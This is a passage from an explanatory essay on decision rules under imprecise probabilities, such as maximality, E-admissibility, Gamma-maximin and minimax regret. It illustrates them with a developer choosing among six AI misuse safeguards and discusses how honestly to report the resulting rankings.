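The smallest lead one safeguard has over another at a common p is never less than its lowest value minus the other's highest value. Maximality therefore rules out everything that interval dominance does, and sometimes more. The two methods differ most when the safeguards rise and fall together, as the filter and blocking do. They agree when one safeguard has the same value at every p. Screening is always worth 2.35, so its smallest lead over identity checks is 2.35 − 2.30 = 0.05 by either method.

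Only these two pairs keep the same order over the whole range, so maximality rules out identity checks and blocking. It keeps the filter, weight protection, account monitoring and screening.

Walley interprets lower expectations as buying prices. As Troffaes explains, the smallest difference between two options is then the most that a person should be ready to pay to swap one for the other. A developer who had blocking would pay up to 0.02 units to switch to the filter. On this interpretation, maximality rules out an option when the developer would pay something to exchange it for a particular alternative.

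### E-admissibility

E-admissibility keeps safeguard a if at least one p in the credal set satisfies

E_p(a) ≥ E_p(b) for every other safeguard b.

Maximality also requires a safeguard to do at least as well as each rival at some p, but the p can be different for each rival. E-admissibility requires a single p at which the safeguard does at least as well as every rival.

Protection of weights, account monitoring and the filter each rank first in part of the range, so E-admissibility keeps these three. It drops screening, which is worth 2.35, because the best of the three is always worth at least 2.40. That minimum occurs at p = 0.40, where protection of weights gives 4 − 1.60 = 2.40 and account monitoring gives 2 + 0.40 = 2.40.

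An E-admissible safeguard always passes the other two rules as well. If it is best at some p, no rival is ahead of it at that p, so no rival can be ahead of it at every p. The results for all six are:

| Safeguard | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stronger content filter | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| 2. Protection of model weights | keeps | keeps | keeps |
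| 3. Account monitoring | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| 4. Identity checks | rules out | rules out | rules out |
| 5. Screening of synthetic DNA orders | keeps | keeps | rules out |
| 6. Blocking whole subject areas | keeps | rules out | rules out |

Few people would defend keeping blocking as an option, since the filter is better at every p. Screening is harder to judge, and supporters of maximality and E-admissibility disagree about whether to keep it.

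### Splitting the money instead of screening

Suppose the developer spends 20% of the budget on protection of weights and 80% on account monitoring. If each part delivers its proportional share of the net benefit, the split is worth

- 0.20 × 0 + 0.80 × 3 = 2.4 against untrained users, and
- 0.20 × 4 + 0.80 × 2 = 2.4 against skilled groups.

This split beats screening by 0.05 whoever attacks, so its advantage does not depend on p. Any split that spends between about 12% and 23% of the money on protecting weights has a higher expected net benefit than screening at every p in the credal set.

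Troffaes uses this mixture to suggest that screening's counterpart in the original example should perhaps not count as optimal. In that example, the mixture is a lottery that chooses one option with a 20% chance and the other with an 80% chance. A developer could always run such a lottery, but it would end up with only one of the two safeguards, whose value would still depend on who attacks. Splitting the money between the safeguards would avoid this problem, but only if their benefits scale with spending.

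To see how much this matters, suppose that each safeguard costs 1 unit, as the filter did earlier. Protecting weights then prevents 1 unit of harm from untrained users and 5 from skilled groups, while account monitoring prevents 4 and 3. Now suppose that the first tenth of a full budget for protecting weights pays only for setup, and the benefit grows steadily after that. A 20% share would buy only a ninth of the protection, and the split would be worth about 2.31 against untrained users and 1.96 against skilled groups. Screening does better against both, and no other split between these two safeguards would beat it at every p.

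If the first money spent on a safeguard did the most good, the split would be worth more than 2.4. It would be worth less if the two safeguards stopped some of the same attacks, and an overlap of 0.05 units in both cases would be enough to cancel its advantage. The condition is doubtful for this pair, because a developer can hire account reviewers one at a time, but a thief needs only one poorly protected copy of the weights.

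Where the split is possible, the analyst can add it to the list of options. Maximality then rules out screening, as E-admissibility already does, because the split beats screening at every p. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003) prove a general result in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. If the credal set includes its boundary and an option is best under none of its distributions, some mixture of the options that are best under at least one distribution beats it under all of them. Adding that mixture to the list, if it is available, therefore makes maximality rule out the option too.

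### The case for E-admissibility

Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, argues against maximality without relying on mixtures, which Levi thinks are seldom all available. Levi's example has two states whose probabilities could be anything, and three options. The first bet gains $55 in one state and loses $45 in the other, the second does the reverse, and the third option is to do nothing. Both bets have an expected value of $5 at even odds, and one of them is worth more at any other odds, so doing nothing is never best.

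Levi then changes the payoffs to a gain of $45 and a loss of $55. When the first state's probability is between 0.45 and 0.55, both bets now have a negative expected value, so doing nothing is best. E-admissibility rules out doing nothing in the first version but allows it in the second. Maximality allows all three options in both versions, because which option in each pair is better still depends on the probability. Levi objects that maximality uses only the order within each pair and ignores the size of the gains and losses.

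Screening has a fixed net benefit of 2.35. Maximality would keep it at any fixed value of at least 2.28, because account monitoring would no longer beat it at every p. E-admissibility would keep it only at 2.40 or above, so it rules screening out while maximality keeps it. If screening's net benefit rose to 2.45, it would be the best safeguard for p between about 0.39 and 0.45, but maximality would still keep the same four safeguards.

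Levi also argues by analogy with belief that people should not choose an option that is best under none of the distributions they still allow, just as they should not accept a statement they have ruled out. A developer who funds screening can work out in advance that, whichever p in the range is right, some other safeguard has an expected net benefit at least 0.05 higher. Even someone who thinks that p has one exact but unknown value would have to agree. Levi had accepted maximality in some special cases in an earlier book, but withdrew this after criticism from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld.

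Schervish, Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Levi give a simpler example. One option pays 1 in the first state and nothing in the second, another pays the reverse, and the third always pays 0.4. The first state's probability is between 0.25 and 0.75. Maximality keeps all three options, because neither bet has an expected value above 0.4 at every probability in that range. E-admissibility rules out the third option, because at each probability at least one of the bets has an expected value of 0.5 or more.

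Schervish and colleagues also show that pairwise comparisons can miss differences between credal sets. In their three-state example, two sets differ only in whether they include one boundary point. Maximality gives the same answers for both sets, even when mixtures are available, while E-admissibility can distinguish them. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2010), in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, show that E-admissibility distinguishes between any two different sets of probabilities. This supports E-admissibility as a theory of what a credal set means, but it will rarely affect a choice of safeguard, because bounds such as "at least 0.28" and "at most 0.70" include their endpoints, and evidence about attackers is never precise enough for a single boundary point to matter.

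### The case for maximality

A supporter of maximality can reply that a developer who drops screening must fund something else, and no single alternative is sure to be better. At p = 0.28, screening is worth 1.23 more than the filter and 0.07 more than account monitoring. At p = 0.70, it is worth 1.15 more than protection of weights. In Walley's terms, the developer would not pay anything to swap screening for any one of these alternatives. Screening also has the highest lower expectation, so Gamma-maximin selects it.

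Bradley also argues that if someone would keep an option in each of two sets of options, they should keep it when the sets are combined, a property called union consistency. Maximality has this property, but E-admissibility does not. In a choice between screening and protection of weights, E-admissibility keeps screening, because screening is better for p above 0.4125. It also keeps screening in a choice between screening and account monitoring, because screening is better for p below 0.35. But when all three safeguards are available, it rules screening out.

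Levi accepts that E-admissibility lacks this property and does not regard that as a fault. For Levi, choosing an E-admissible option means judging it best under some permissible distribution, which can differ from one choice to the next. The screening example supports this reply. Protection of weights is better than screening below 0.4125, and account monitoring is better than screening above 0.35, so screening is never best. Comparing screening with one rival at a time does not show this, because neither rival is better over the whole range.

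Bradley also questions the use of mixtures. Someone who has to choose from a given list has no obvious reason to care that an option would lose to a mixture that isn't on the list. If the developer cannot buy a fifth of a weight-protection programme, the fact that the 20/80 split would beat screening is not a reason to reject screening. This seems right, but Levi's objection that screening is never best still applies when no split is possible.

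According to Levi, Walley thought it reasonable to assume that mixtures of options are available. Maximality and E-admissibility then agree, and the dispute is only about wording. Levi replied that on this assumption nobody could ever face a choice between just two options, because every mixture of them would also be available.

*Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) shows that, among rules that meet certain shared conditions, the E-admissibility rules are exactly those with a property called mixing. Mixing means that if a mixture of an option's rivals would be enough to rule it out, the rule must reject that option even when only the unmixed rivals are available. Under the same conditions, the maximality rules are exactly those that are binary, meaning that they keep an option whenever it survives each comparison with a single rival. De Bock proves that a rule meeting the shared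 conditions can have both properties only if the credal set contains just one distribution. *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld* (2021) suggests that a strong way of judging one uncertain quantity irrelevant to another might be used to argue for mixing, and so for E-admissibility.

The question underlying these properties is whether people may reject an option before they can name a better one. De Bock interprets a rejection as the conviction that at least one other option is better, even if the person does not know which. On that reading, the developer may reject screening. Maximality would first require the developer to name one safeguard that is better than screening at every p, and there isn't one.

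Bradley treats passing maximality as necessary for an option to be reasonable, but not as enough to justify choosing it, because some options that pass are still poor. For example, take a coin whose bias is completely unknown. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. Another pays £1 only if the next ten tosses all land heads, plus a tiny bonus whatever happens. The second bet looks far worse, but maximality and the stricter E-admissibility both keep it, because it is slightly better if the coin never lands heads. Bradley's slides for the same work include a "very weak" reading of the options that remain, on which we can say only that the best one is among them. That reading fits maximality in the safeguards example. Whichever p is right, the four safeguards that maximality keeps include the best one, but they also include screening, which is never the best.

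If the task is only to rule safeguards out and no split is possible, maximality seems the safer rule. Each safeguard it removes has a specific replacement that is better at every p, which is easy to explain to a board. E-admissibility is a useful further test because it shows that the only case for screening is caution about not knowing p. A developer who keeps screening should give that reason and not suggest that screening might have the highest expected net benefit.

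### A rule between the two

*Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) proposes a rule whose strictness the analyst can adjust. As under maximality, an option has to do at least as well as each rival under some distribution in the set, and the distribution may differ from rival to rival. But no two of these distributions may be further apart than a chosen limit, ε. The rule becomes E-admissibility when ε = 0, because a single distribution then has to work for every rival, and maximality when ε is large enough to cover the whole set.

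The paper explains the idea with a panel of experts. Under E-admissibility, a decision-maker may choose an option only if at least one expert thinks it is the best. Under maximality, a decision-maker may choose an option if, for each rival, some expert thinks the option is at least as good, however much those experts disagree. The intermediate rule limits how much they may disagree.

Screening does as well as protection of weights only if p is at least 0.4125, and as well as account monitoring only if p is at most 0.35. Two experts at those values would differ by 0.0625, about 15% of the width of the credal set. Jansen and colleagues measure distance by adding up the differences in the probabilities of all the states. The gap therefore counts twice, once for untrained users and once for skilled groups, and screening remains if ε is at least 0.125. In their example, two options have equal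 lower expectations and neither is E-admissible, but one passes their test at ε = 0.2 while the other still fails at 0.3.

The analyst must still choose ε, which may be as hard to defend as a single value of p. Reporting the smallest ε at which a safeguard qualifies is probably more useful. Screening comes close to being E-admissible, but blocking whole subject areas does not qualify at any ε, because the filter beats it at every p.

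### Calculating the results

With two states, the analyst can apply all three rules by hand because the extremes fall at the ends of the range for p. With more states, each check usually becomes a *linear program*, a standard computer calculation that finds the smallest or largest value of a weighted sum within given bounds. Here n is the number of safeguards.

The analyst can start by removing any safeguard if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. This removes none of the six. The check matters if the credal set allows a probability of zero for some state, because a safeguard that is worse only in that state could then tie for best, and E-admissibility would keep it.

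Interval dominance comes next, as a quick screen. For n safeguards, it takes 2n − 1 linear programs. The first n find the lower expectation of each safeguard, and the other n − 1 compare the highest lower expectation with the upper expectations of the other safeguards. Six safeguards take 11 linear programs, and fifty take 99.

Maximality takes up to n(n − 1) linear programs, one for each ordered pair, or 30 for six safeguards. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2019), in *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions*, halve that number by first ranking the options under any one distribution in the set. Only a higher-ranked option can beat another at every p, so the analyst can skip the other comparisons. At p = 0.50, the order is account monitoring, screening, the filter and protection of weights (tied), blocking, and identity checks. This leaves at most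 15 comparisons. If we compare each safeguard with those above it, starting from the top, and stop when one beats it at every p, we need only 11.

The computer can also stop each comparison early, because only the sign of the smallest difference matters. Once it finds one distribution under which an option does at least as well as its rival, that rival cannot rule the option out.

Utkin and Augustin (2005), in *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information*, test E-admissibility with one linear program per option. The program searches the credal set for a distribution under which the option is at least as good as every rival. Screening fails the test because it matches protection of weights only if p is at least 0.4125, and account monitoring only if p is at most 0.35. The filter passes because it is at least as good as every rival for any p from two thirds to 0.70.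 *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) suggests running this test only on the options that survive maximality, which reduces the six programs in the example to four.

Finding every E-admissible mixture as well can take much more work. In the worst case, n options require n! linear programs, or 720 for six options, but Troffaes gives a smaller maximum when few of the unmixed options are E-admissible. If three of the six are, at most nine linear programs are needed.

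Screening by interval dominance first does not always save time. Nakharutai and colleagues tested several methods on random problems with up to 256 options and 64 states. The screen sped up a method that solves one large linear program per option, but not the methods that compare options in pairs. Their own method was the fastest in every test, and it was faster without the screen. For a few dozen safeguards the computing time hardly matters, and the screen is still worth doing because anyone can check it by hand from a table.

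These methods assume that the credal set is defined by linear constraints, such as bounds on probabilities and expected values. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and interval dominance* (2021) warns that some independence assumptions lead to non-linear constraints, which need other techniques. An analyst who assumes that two layers of protection fail independently may run into this problem.

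### What happens as the credal set shrinks

If new evidence rules out some distributions and adds none, a safeguard that any of the three rules has dropped stays dropped under that rule. Lower expectations cannot fall and upper expectations cannot rise, so interval dominance still removes every safeguard it removed before. Maximality drops a safeguard when another is better at every p in the set, and that other safeguard is still better at every p in the smaller set. E-admissibility drops a safeguard that is best at no p in the set, and such a safeguard cannot be best at any p that remains. The following table shows the effect on the example.

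| Range for p | Interval dominance keeps | Maximality keeps | E-admissibility keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | all six | all six | 1, 2, 3, 6 |
| 0.28 to 0.70 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 0.36 to 0.60 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 0.45 to 0.52 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Even when p could take any value, E-admissibility rules out identity checks and screening. It retains blocking because blocking is best when p is above 0.75. In the last row, all three rules leave only account monitoring, but the range for p in that row came from dropping the 19 unclear cases in the records of past attacks, so the agreement is no more reliable than the decision to drop them.

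The table also shows that either of two findings would settle the dispute over screening. If the developer learned that p was above 0.35, account monitoring would beat screening throughout the remaining range. If the developer learned instead that p was below 0.41, protection of weights would. In either case, maximality would rule out screening too. The filter is E-admissible only because the range extends slightly past two thirds. If the upper bound fell from 0.70 to 0.66, both maximality and E-admissibility would rule it out.

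## Ranking by the worst case: Gamma-maximin, Hurwicz weights and minimax regret

Maximality leaves the developer with four safeguards and E-admissibility leaves three, but the budget covers only one. Other rules use the same credal set to choose a single safeguard by adding an attitude to uncertainty, such as caution. Depending on the attitude, the rules below choose screening of synthetic DNA orders, protection of model weights or account monitoring out of the six safeguards.

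### Gamma-maximin

Gamma-maximin ranks safeguards by their lower expectations and picks the highest. (Gamma is a traditional letter for the set of distributions, and "maximin" is short for maximising the minimum.) Screening comes first with 2.35, just ahead of account monitoring with 2.28. The rule evaluates each safeguard at the p that is worst for it, which is 0.28 for the filter and 0.70 for protection of weights. Because this p differs between safeguards, the rule can pick screening even though screening is not best at any single p.

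The rule's best-known defence is *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior* (1989), by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. They begin with conditions on a person's preferences, two of which matter most to their argument. One is a liking for hedges: if two options seem equally good, a mixture of them should seem at least as good as either. For example, half the filter and half the protection of weights would be worth 2 against untrained users and 2 against skilled groups, so the mixture's value would not depend on p.

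The other condition weakens the *independence axiom*, under which mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two a person prefers. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has the same value in every state, since such an option cannot hedge against anything. They prove that a person meets these two conditions and some more routine ones exactly when they choose as if by Gamma-maximin over some set of distributions. The common choices in Ellsberg's urn fit Gamma-maximin, because both times people take the bet with the higher minimum expected value.

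The theorem gives a developer less support than it may seem to. One of its routine conditions is that the person can rank every pair of options, which rules out incomparability. The set of distributions also comes from the person's choices, and it need not match the set that the evidence leaves open. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, draws the same distinction for Leonard Savage's older theorem about expected utility, in which the probabilities summarise hypothetical choices and need not describe anyone's real uncertainty.

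### The best case, Hurwicz weights and regret

The *best-case rule*, or Gamma-maximax, picks the option with the highest upper expectation, which here is protection of weights at 2.88. The rule is the opposite extreme from Gamma-maximin, and few people would defend such optimism in a decision about safety.

The economist Leonard Hurwicz proposed a compromise in the early 1950s. If w is the weight on the lower expectation, a safeguard's score is

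w × lower expectation + (1 − w) × upper expectation.

Protection of weights scores 2.88 − 1.68w, account monitoring 2.70 − 0.42w, and screening 2.35. Protection of weights ranks first when w is below about 0.14, account monitoring when w is between about 0.14 and 0.83, and screening when w is higher. Screening's lower expectation is 0.07 higher than account monitoring's, and its upper expectation is 0.35 lower, so a developer who picks screening by this rule must give the lower expectation at least five times as much weight as the upper.

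*Minimax regret* compares each safeguard with what the developer could have had. The regret of safeguard a at a given p is

(highest expected net benefit of any safeguard at p) − E_p(a).

Minimax regret picks the safeguard whose largest regret over the credal set is smallest. In the example, the largest regret always falls at one end of the range for p. At p = 0.28, the best safeguard is protection of weights, with 2.88, so screening has a regret of 0.53 and account monitoring 0.60. At p = 0.70, the best is the filter, with 2.80, and the regrets are 0.45 for screening and 0.10 for account monitoring. The rule picks screening because its largest regret is 0.53, compared with 0.60 for account monitoring, even though account monitoring has much less regret at p = 0.70.

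| Safeguard | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Largest regret | Expected net benefit at p = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stronger content filter | 1.12 | 2.80 | 1.76 | 1.96 |
| 2. Protection of model weights | 1.20 | 2.88 | 1.60 | 2.04 |
| 3. Account monitoring | 2.28 | 2.70 | 0.60 | 2.49 |
| 4. Identity checks | 1.25 | 2.30 | 1.55 | 1.78 |
| 5. Screening of synthetic DNA orders | 2.35 | 2.35 | 0.53 | 2.35 |
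| 6. Blocking whole subject areas | 0.93 | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.86 |
| Safeguard picked | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) measures regret against a higher standard, the net benefit available to someone who knows who will attack. That person would block whole subject areas against untrained users, for a net benefit of 4.1, and protect the weights against skilled groups, for a net benefit of 4. The standard is therefore 4.1p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 0.1p. Screening still has the lowest maximum regret, but only narrowly, at 1.72 against 1.75, so an analyst who reports a minimax regret result should say which standard they used.

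The last column ranks the safeguards at the midpoint of the range, p = 0.49, where account monitoring comes first. With only two states, a safeguard's expected net benefit at the midpoint is exactly the average of its lower and upper expectations, so the midpoint ranking is the Hurwicz rule with w = 0.5. Choosing the midpoint therefore means choosing to give good and bad possibilities equal weight, and that choice also needs a defence.

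None of these rules makes the safeguards comparable. Under each rule, the order of account monitoring and screening still depends on p. Gamma-maximin ranks protection of weights above the filter, 1.20 to 1.12, but the 0.1 improvement to the filter from the earlier small-improvement test reverses that order, even though the two safeguards remain incomparable. The order comes from the attitude to uncertainty built into the rule, so a developer who relies on it should state and justify that attitude. Manski accepts that, under any rule of this type, one can call a choice reasonable but not optimal when no option does at least as well as the others in every state.

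### Manski's case for minimax regret

Manski writes about *partial identification*, an economist's term for cases in which data and credible assumptions narrow a quantity to a range, but more data of the same kind could not narrow it to a point. The developer has a similar problem with the 19 unclear records of past attacks.

Manski favours minimax regret because it measures how much could be lost by not knowing the truth. Maximin ranks options only by their worst outcomes, even where every alternative would turn out just as badly. When a decision is based on sample data, regret in a given state is the probability of choosing wrongly multiplied by the loss from that mistake. If a pilot study has a 20% chance of favouring the wrong one of two safeguards, and the loss from that mistake would be 0.5 units, the regret is 0.1 units. Manski contrasts this with the usual statistical test, which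 limits the chance of wrongly abandoning the status quo to 5% and commonly allows a 10% to 20% chance of the opposite mistake, however large the loss from either.

Minimax regret also favours splitting a budget. Manski considers two treatments, A and B, whose average results lie between known lower bounds (L) and upper bounds (U), and neither of which is certain to be better. The rule gives B the share

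(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)].

If the filter (A) and protection of weights (B) were the only safeguards, protection of weights would get 1.76 / (1.76 + 1.60), or about 52% of the money. The largest regret would be about 0.84, compared with 1.60 if all the money went to protection of weights. This again assumes that benefits scale with spending.

In Manski's setting, maximin does not split between the two treatments, because both could have their worst results at once. The filter and protection of weights cannot both have their worst results at once, since one does worst when p is low and the other when p is high. If these were the only two safeguards, Gamma-maximin would split the money evenly between them, which is worth an expected 2.00 at every p. With all six safeguards available, it would drop screening in favour of the 20/80 split between protection of weights and account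 monitoring, which is worth 2.40 at every p.

Unlike Gamma-maximin, minimax regret can change its answer when an option it would not have picked is removed. Without protection of weights on the list, no option beats screening at p = 0.28. Account monitoring then trails the best available option by at most 0.10 anywhere in the range, while screening trails by up to 0.45, so the pick moves from screening to account monitoring. A supporter can defend this as the rule's purpose, since an option that nobody can choose is no longer an opportunity to miss. But a developer who uses the rule has to defend the list of candidates as carefully as the range for p.

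### When caution is worth its price

Averages are a good guide when a decision recurs often, because good and bad results tend to even out, and when people can correct their mistakes. The worst harms from AI may meet neither condition. Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights or undo an epidemic, and a developer may not get a second chance to learn who its attackers were. This gives some reason to prefer a safeguard whose value depends little on who the attackers are, even if its expected benefit is somewhat lower.

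Another argument for Gamma-maximin comes from game theory. As Troffaes notes, the rule is the best one can do against an opponent who picks the most damaging distribution from the credal set. Attackers, unlike nature, might seem to be such opponents, but the argument does not apply to the six-safeguard example, which assumes that the choice of safeguard does not change p. Where attackers do react to that choice, the net benefits should include estimates of their reactions, which a pessimistic rule cannot replace.

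The net benefits should also include the size of a catastrophe. A developer who has already counted an epidemic as an enormous loss would count the same harm twice by being extra cautious without a further reason. Irreversibility can be such a reason if the common unit leaves out the value of being able to change course.

Gamma-maximin protects against not knowing a probability rather than against a terrible outcome. A hypothetical seventh safeguard is worth 3 units in 99 years out of 100 but fails disastrously in the other, losing 60. Its expected net benefit is 0.99 × 3 − 0.01 × 60 = 2.37, so Gamma-maximin would choose it over screening. If the chance of disaster were known only to lie between 1% and 2%, the safeguard's lower expectation would be 0.98 × 3 − 0.02 × 60 = 1.74, and the rule would reject it.

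*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (October 2026) makes the same criticism of rules that use only expected values and tests a combination that deals with both problems. The combination applies Gamma-maximin to the worst part of the losses, measured by *conditional value-at-risk*, the average loss in, say, the worst 5% of cases. In one experiment, a simulated car could take a long, safe route or a short one across three hazardous squares. The short route was better on average, but about 27% of drives along it ended in a crash. Each agent planned from a fixed set of records with many observations of the safe squares and few of the hazardous ones.

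An agent that maximised expected reward, using single estimates of the crash probabilities, always took the short route. A second agent used the same estimates but focused on the worst losses. It also took the short route when it had few observations, because they included no crashes and it therefore estimated the crash probability as zero. A third agent, which focused on the worst losses but used a credal set, never crashed, even with few observations. The last two agents differed only in the credal set, so the experiment is good evidence that using a set of probabilities can prevent a disaster that would be missed with a single estimate. It is weaker evidence for plain Gamma-maximin, which would have taken the short route once the crash probability was well known, because that route was better on average.

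The paper also tested the combined method on medical images that the researchers had corrupted at five levels of severity. At every level, its worst losses were no higher than those of the rival methods. Its average loss was slightly higher than theirs when the corruption was mild and lower when it was severe. Being cautious meant giving up little average performance here, but the amount depends on the options. In the safeguards example, choosing screening over account monitoring lowers expected net benefit by up to 0.35 and raises it by at most 0.07.

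### Dependence on the edge of the set

A common objection is that these rules depend on the edges of the credal set, which are usually its least certain part. Gamma-maximin picks screening only if the lower bound on p is 0.35 or less. The developer's bound of 0.28 assumes that all 19 unclear attack records involved mostly skilled attackers. If investigators found that four of them involved mostly untrained attackers, the bound would rise to 18/50 = 0.36, and Gamma-maximin would pick account monitoring. Minimax regret is even more sensitive. It switches to account monitoring once the lower bound passes 0.31, which would take only two such findings, or once the upper bound passes about 0.74. When the credal set comes from a panel of experts, Gamma-maximin in effect judges each safeguard by the opinion of the expert most pessimistic about it.

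The other rules depend on the edges too, as supporters can point out, since the filter is only just E-admissible. But under E-admissibility a misplaced edge adds a safeguard to the admissible ones or removes one, while under Gamma-maximin it can change which single safeguard the rule picks. An analyst who uses Gamma-maximin should therefore report the bound at which the pick changes, which is easy to calculate and lets readers judge whether the evidence is good enough.

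### A single answer in total ignorance

Troffaes observes that Gamma-maximin and the best-case rule usually select one option even under complete ignorance. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, Gamma-maximin would compare the safeguards' worst net benefits and again pick screening, with 2.35 against 2 for account monitoring. Minimax regret would also pick screening, with a largest regret of 1.75 against 2. A board told only that screening ranked first could not tell whether the developer had studied 48 past cases or none.

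Under these rules, better evidence can only confirm the chosen safeguard or replace it, sometimes with one the rule had previously rejected, whereas it shortens the lists left by maximality and E-admissibility.

The reply is that people in complete ignorance still have to act, and a rule that gave them no answer would not help. That seems to justify using the rule, but it does not justify reporting the pick on its own. The developer can avoid the problem by reporting each safeguard's lower and upper expectations alongside the pick.

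### Hedging and the independence axiom

Gamma-maximin violates the full independence axiom. It ranks screening above the filter, with lower expectations of 2.35 and 1.12. If each is mixed half and half with a third safeguard, protection of weights, the ranking reverses. The mixture with screening has an expected net benefit of 0.5 × 2.35 + 0.5 × (4 − 4p), which falls to about 1.78 at p = 0.70, while the mixture with the filter is worth 2.00 at every p. Gamma-maximin therefore ranks the mixture with the filter higher, although both mixtures contain the same share of protection of weights.

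Gilboa and Schmeidler defend this reversal as sensible. The filter and weight protection cover each other's weak cases, while screening has no weak case to cover. This is a good argument when a developer is dividing a budget, because the developer gets both safeguards and therefore a real hedge. It is less convincing when the developer chooses between the safeguards at random and ends up with only one.

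### When Gamma-maximin rejects its own advice

In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) base a further objection on such reversals. They ask which plan a decision rule permits when the person using it does not yet know which choice they will face. A rule is *self-undermining* if it rules out every plan that follows the rule.

Suppose there is an even chance that a regulator will make the developer spend the whole budget on protecting weights. Otherwise, the developer may choose freely among the six safeguards, but it must write instructions for that choice today. The regulator's decision is unrelated to who will attack. As with the mixtures above, a plan to fund screening has a lower expectation of about 1.78, and a plan to fund the filter has one of 2.00, the highest of the six. Under Gamma-maximin, the developer should therefore plan to fund the filter. If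 the regulator then leaves the choice open, the developer should fund screening under the same rule, even though it has learned nothing new about the attackers.

Pettigrew and colleagues use a version of Ellsberg's urn in which each bet that people usually reject pays £1 more than before. Gamma-maximin still makes the usual choice in both pairs. But if there is an even chance of facing either pair, then whatever colour the ball is, the expected payoff is £5 for the two usual choices and £6 for the two opposite ones. Pessimism about the urn therefore cannot justify making the usual choices in both pairs.

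Any failure of the independence axiom produces some case like these, though perhaps only for carefully chosen odds. Pettigrew and colleagues also prove a more general result, which requires several conditions:

- The person has one exact probability distribution over the choices they might face, and it is independent of the state of the world.
- The possible choices are varied enough that, under any exact probabilities for the states, a tie for the best option has probability zero. An example is an offer to sell a £1 bet at a price that could be anything from £0 to £1.
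- Whichever exact probabilities for the states one takes, there is some chance of a choice in which Gamma-maximin allows an option that is not best under them.
- The available plans include, for any exact probabilities, a plan that always maximises expected value under them.

Under these conditions, Gamma-maximin rules out the plan of following Gamma-maximin. (If the rule sometimes allows several options, the result applies to plans that give each of them some chance of being chosen.) Maximising expected value under a single distribution never rules out its own plan in this way. Maximality and E-admissibility do so only in a weaker sense, since they permit at least some of the plans that follow them, as long as the credal set allows the coming choice to be independent of the state.

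In an earlier draft, *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) assumes that all choices between two options in two states, with payoffs between 0 and 1, are equally likely. He calculates that someone who uses Gamma-maximin with a probability range from 0.1 to 0.3 should then, by that rule's own standard, prefer to use the midpoint, 0.2, as a single probability. By contrast, someone who uses plain maximin or the original Hurwicz rule, neither of which uses probabilities, has no reason by that rule's own standard to switch. This result is unimpressive for maximin, because any rule might face a choice in which every option gives the lowest possible payoff, so all rules have the same worst case.

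One reply is that Gamma-maximin is meant for ordinary choices, not for choices between plans. Pettigrew and colleagues answer that its supporters present it as a general theory, and that for any choice between plans there is an ordinary choice with the same payoffs and probabilities. A developer writing instructions for next year's budget is also making an ordinary decision.

A more promising reply is that the general proof applies only with exact odds, and a developer who cannot give a single probability for its attackers will seldom have exact odds for what a regulator will do. Pettigrew and colleagues still find it troubling that merely learning those odds could force someone to abandon either the rule or the plan.

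The developer could also use Gamma-maximin once, to choose a plan, and then keep to it. In the lecture handout *Choosing from a point of view*, Pettigrew (2025) lists this "resolute" approach among the possible defences, and notes that with a set of probabilities it amounts to a version of the view that several exact probabilities are permissible. The example shows why, since a developer who keeps to the plan and funds the filter makes the same choice as someone who is sure that p is above two thirds.

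## Is reporting incomparability more honest than giving a single ranking?

Once the developer has narrowed down the six safeguards, it has to tell a board, an auditor or a regulator what it found. It could report that the remaining safeguards are incomparable, or choose one value of p and report a ranking. To report honestly, the developer should not assert more than the evidence supports or withhold what it believes.

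The demands can conflict. Suppose the records of past attacks support only the range from 0.28 to 0.70, but everyone on the team would privately put p near 0.60. A ranking at p = 0.60 would put account monitoring first, with 2.60, but it would present a hunch as a finding. If the team reports only that the safeguards are incomparable, it withholds an opinion that might be useful to the board.

Philosophers have mostly argued about the beliefs behind such reports, particularly whether a rational person may hold a set of probabilities instead of a single one. *Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) separates this question from how to communicate a belief. The arguments still matter for reports because a ranking is no better supported than the value of p that produced it.

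### Arbitrary points and arbitrary ranges

Levi wrote in 1985 that with some evidence, a numerically exact judgement would be "unwarranted and arbitrary", and Kaplan calls the demand for exact probabilities "the sin of false precision". Elga quotes both in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (2010), but uses a pair of bets to argue that rational people still need exact probabilities.

In the example, the ranking of the filter and protection of weights reverses at p = 0.50. If the analyst uses only the 29 records that investigators could classify, p is 14/29, or about 0.48, and protection of weights leads 2.07 to 1.93. If investigators had classified one of the 15 skilled cases the other way, p would be 15/29, or about 0.52, and the filter would lead by the same margin.

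Critics answer that a range replaces one arbitrary number with two. *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* (Carr 2019) argues that sets of probabilities are open to the same charge of arbitrariness that was supposed to motivate them. Carr would keep precise probabilities and add uncertainty about what one ought to believe. DiGiovanni concedes that the ends of a range are arbitrary, and thinks that beliefs are often too vague to have exact boundaries. But DiGiovanni holds that a range is still less arbitrary than a single number, and that having to make some choices arbitrarily doesn't justify making all of them that way.

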